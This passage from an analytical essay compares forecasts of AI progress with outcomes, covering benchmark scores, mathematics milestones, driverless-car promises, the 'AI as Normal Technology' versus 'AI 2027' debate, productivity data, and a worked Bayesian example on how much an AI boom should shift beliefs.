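Newer tests had the same outcome. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts from 2025 with what happened over the following months. Todd had argued early in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, but several of his own forecasts were far too low.

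| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57% (superforecasters) | 68% |
| MATH, June 2022 | 13% (superforecasters) | 50% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

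Todd gives two reasons for his misses. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall partway back to the older trend. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a model that scores badly may be only a few such improvements away from a good score.

Forecasters have overestimated some aspects of AI progress and underestimated others. In 2019 Open Philanthropy funded a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and they showed no bias across all the questions. They barely beat chance, with an average score of 0.7, where zero means spreading the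 probability evenly over the possible answers. The site's average for comparable questions was 2.2. Some of the questions were odd measures of AI progress, such as a set about the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations.

People who forecast politics well might do badly at forecasting AI progress, plausibly because they rely on habits that suit short-term questions. Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for such questions. Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. In a tournament that ends before the disaster happens, a forecaster who says zero every year will score slightly better than one who says 2 per cent, even though 2 per cent is the correct forecast.

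### From olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics gives the clearest test, because people can usually agree on whether a problem has been solved. In a 2022 tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster said 2035, and the median specialist in AI said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the specialists at 8.6 per cent.

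Across four AI benchmarks in the tournament, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the specialists about 25 per cent. Both groups erred in the same direction, the specialists by less. These results are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single event with a 2.3 per cent forecast, which could be bad luck.

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers took part in another of Grace's surveys. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a long-standing maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, on 20 November 2026. By that account, the median forecast was about 28 years too late, and it had been made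 less than two years earlier.

djbinder also counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, ranked by how often papers mention them, people and machines had resolved. The total for the previous six months was 32, more than for the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Before that, the record for a year was four.

A count of solved problems should be read alongside the number attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives both for the largest single release, OpenAI's of October 2026. The company had set its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9 per cent. Of those results, 63 per cent were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems. That success rate is low, but the achievement is remarkable because people had failed to solve any of them. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary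 computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

Success in mathematics may be a poor guide to other work, where machines can't check the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for a much broader milestone, AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Respondents answered in April and May, before most of the results in mathematics. Their record on benchmarks is a good reason to expect an earlier date than they gave, but we can't infer from it how much earlier, because a benchmark is far narrower than the full range of office jobs.

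### Who forecast well

Todd judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most, that AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when company heads predict something within "six months", readers should interpret that as six to eighteen months.

AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions about AI, gives much harsher verdicts. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true on time. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code.

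Five predictions chosen for their prominence are too weak a sample to establish a track record. The two verdicts also differ because AI Forecast Ledger judges predictions by their deadlines, while Todd allows for delay. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's own code contributions in September 2026, eighteen months after his prediction. His date would have badly misled a college planning the next year's courses, but his forecast would still have been useful to someone choosing a career.

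Writers on AI risk have a mixed forecasting record, but their recent forecasts have been good. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that effective altruists were letting speculation about AI distract them from the world's poor. He now says in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he was wrong. He credits Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford with predicting 2025 very accurately at the end of 2024, except that they underestimated AI companies' revenue. He also credits Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would be $520 billion in 2026. Investment was on course for $650 billion or more.

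Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, which funds much of this community, and he picked forecasters who had done well. Others did less well. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute expected its own project to produce an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Sempere notes that the same institute failed to foresee the rise of language models, the technology that people now worry about. Yudkowsky did better than the tournament on the olympiad. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano, another safety researcher who expected steadier progress, both thought gold by 2025 was unlikely, but Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more and Christiano at about 8 per cent.

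Critics are harder to score because few gave dates. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics, the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus was wrong about that. But he also published predictions that AGI would not arrive in 2025 and that AI agents would remain unreliable that year outside narrow uses, and he was closer to the truth on both points than Musk or Altman.

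People who forecast AI's speed well disagreed about its dangers. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked its 2022 tournament three years later, it found no relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw. The good record of some AI-risk writers is therefore a reason to trust their timelines, but only a weak reason to trust their estimates of the danger.

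### Eleven years of driverless cars

The gap between what a machine can do and how many people use it is easiest to see with self-driving cars. In October 2015, a prototype from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car. Businesses soon promised that everyone would travel this way.

| Promise | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
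| Musk: complete autonomy in about two years | December 2015 | Tesla's customers still had to watch the road in December 2017 |
| Ford: cars without a steering wheel, in a taxi service by 2021 | August 2016 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | September 2016 | In 2021 almost every Lyft still had a driver |
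| Musk: over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | April 2019 | Tesla started a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, five years after the ride in Austin. The service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Waymo admitted riders gradually at first, but its *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a car.

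California publishes the best figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports just over 1.5 million driverless rides there in September, about 357,000 a week and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Waymo has a real business, but its share of traffic is tiny. Its cars covered 33.3 million miles in California between July and September, about 0.04 per cent of the roughly 80 billion miles people in the state drive each quarter. Nearly half of Waymo's miles had no passenger, and staff helped the cars remotely about four times for every 100 rides. Growth has also been uneven. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in the middle of the year, and ridership fell over the summer.

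The promoters of 2016 were wrong, and so were some of the sceptics. Unlike most critics, Rodney Brooks publishes dated predictions and grades them every year. In January 2018 he wrote that a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points would not come to a major American city before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks was right to doubt the popular dates, and had good reasons for it, but his own forecast was too pessimistic.

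A demonstration shows that a machine can do a task once, under good conditions. A driverless taxi service has to work millions of times, in fog, roadworks and crowds, with somebody liable for every crash. The company also has to buy and maintain the cars and get permission from each state. AI that works through a screen avoids several of these obstacles, which is one reason ChatGPT spread much faster than driverless cars. Driverless cars are therefore a better reference class for AI in medicine, where a mistake can kill someone, than for AI in programming, where a programmer can test the code.

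The lag has just begun for the new mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he has no doubt that some of the ideas behind them will be useful once people understand them.

### A normal technology or an explosion

In April 2025 two groups published opposing forecasts of AI progress. One of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of adopting those products. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed little else. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and even more slowly where mistakes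 are dangerous.

"AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which an AI company uses its systems mainly to speed up its own work, first programming and then AI research, so each generation builds the next one faster. An AI better than any human programmer arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year.

Much of the disagreement is about that single company. An AI laboratory can start using its new model the day it is ready, while hospitals and banks may take decades to reorganise. If faster research is all it takes to reach superintelligence, slow adoption elsewhere won't delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research has bottlenecks too, because researchers have to test their methods in the real world to learn what is wrong with them.

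In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, but that strong AGI would not be one if companies built and deployed it soon. They expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon but perhaps still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The remaining dispute is much narrower than the two titles suggest, and is mostly over whether strong AGI is coming soon.

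American economic statistics do little to settle it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before, close to the average since the 1940s. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, according to Axios, but that partly reflected spending on AI infrastructure such as data centres, which raises output whether or not anyone uses them to do better work.

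Narayanan and Kapoor would expect ordinary productivity growth, but AI 2027 also places most of the economic upheaval after 2026. AI could be useful and still have an effect too small to see in the productivity figures. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025. If those tasks take up the same share of working time, and AI cuts the time they need by a quarter, it saves about 1.4 per cent of working hours. Spread over three years, that adds less than half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which other influences can easily obscure.

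METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project's forecasters infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of their scenario (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

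Much depends on an uncertain number, which METR would not have been surprised to find anywhere between 1.3 and 3. At 1.3, there would be little left to explain. Still, the AI 2027 group deserves some attention. By its own scoring, events had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed before this update. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. But the scenario's most important claims are about what happens once AI does the research, which nobody has yet observed. A good record on revenue is little evidence of whether those claims are right, and past forecasters who were right about a machine were often wrong about its effects.

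### How much a boom should change your mind

Bayes' rule, the method behind the accountancy forecast, can also show how much weight to give excitement about AI as evidence. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will transform the economy within twenty years. She then sees a boom, with headlines, soaring share prices and executives promising abundance. Technologies that really do transform the economy are preceded by a boom 90 per cent of the time, let us say, but so are 60 per cent of those that disappoint. Her new probability is

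$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 27\%$$

The boom has changed her estimate by only seven percentage points, because booms are common before both successes and failures. If they were equally common before both, her estimate should not change at all.

Now she learns something more specific, for instance that companies which bought AI systems a year ago are renewing their contracts and giving the systems harder work. Suppose she would see this in 70 per cent of the cases where the technology succeeds and 30 per cent of those where it disappoints. Then

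$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.7}{0.27 \times 0.7 + 0.73 \times 0.3} \approx 47\%$$

(using the unrounded 27.3 per cent). The second piece of evidence changed her estimate almost three times as much as the first, although it is much less newsworthy.

Her starting point still matters a great deal. If she had started at 5 per cent, the same two observations would have brought her to about 16 per cent. The second step is valid only if the figures of 70 and 30 per cent still hold once a boom is under way. If companies renew their contracts mainly because their competitors do, renewals will be nearly as common when the technology disappoints as when it succeeds, so she will have counted the boom twice.
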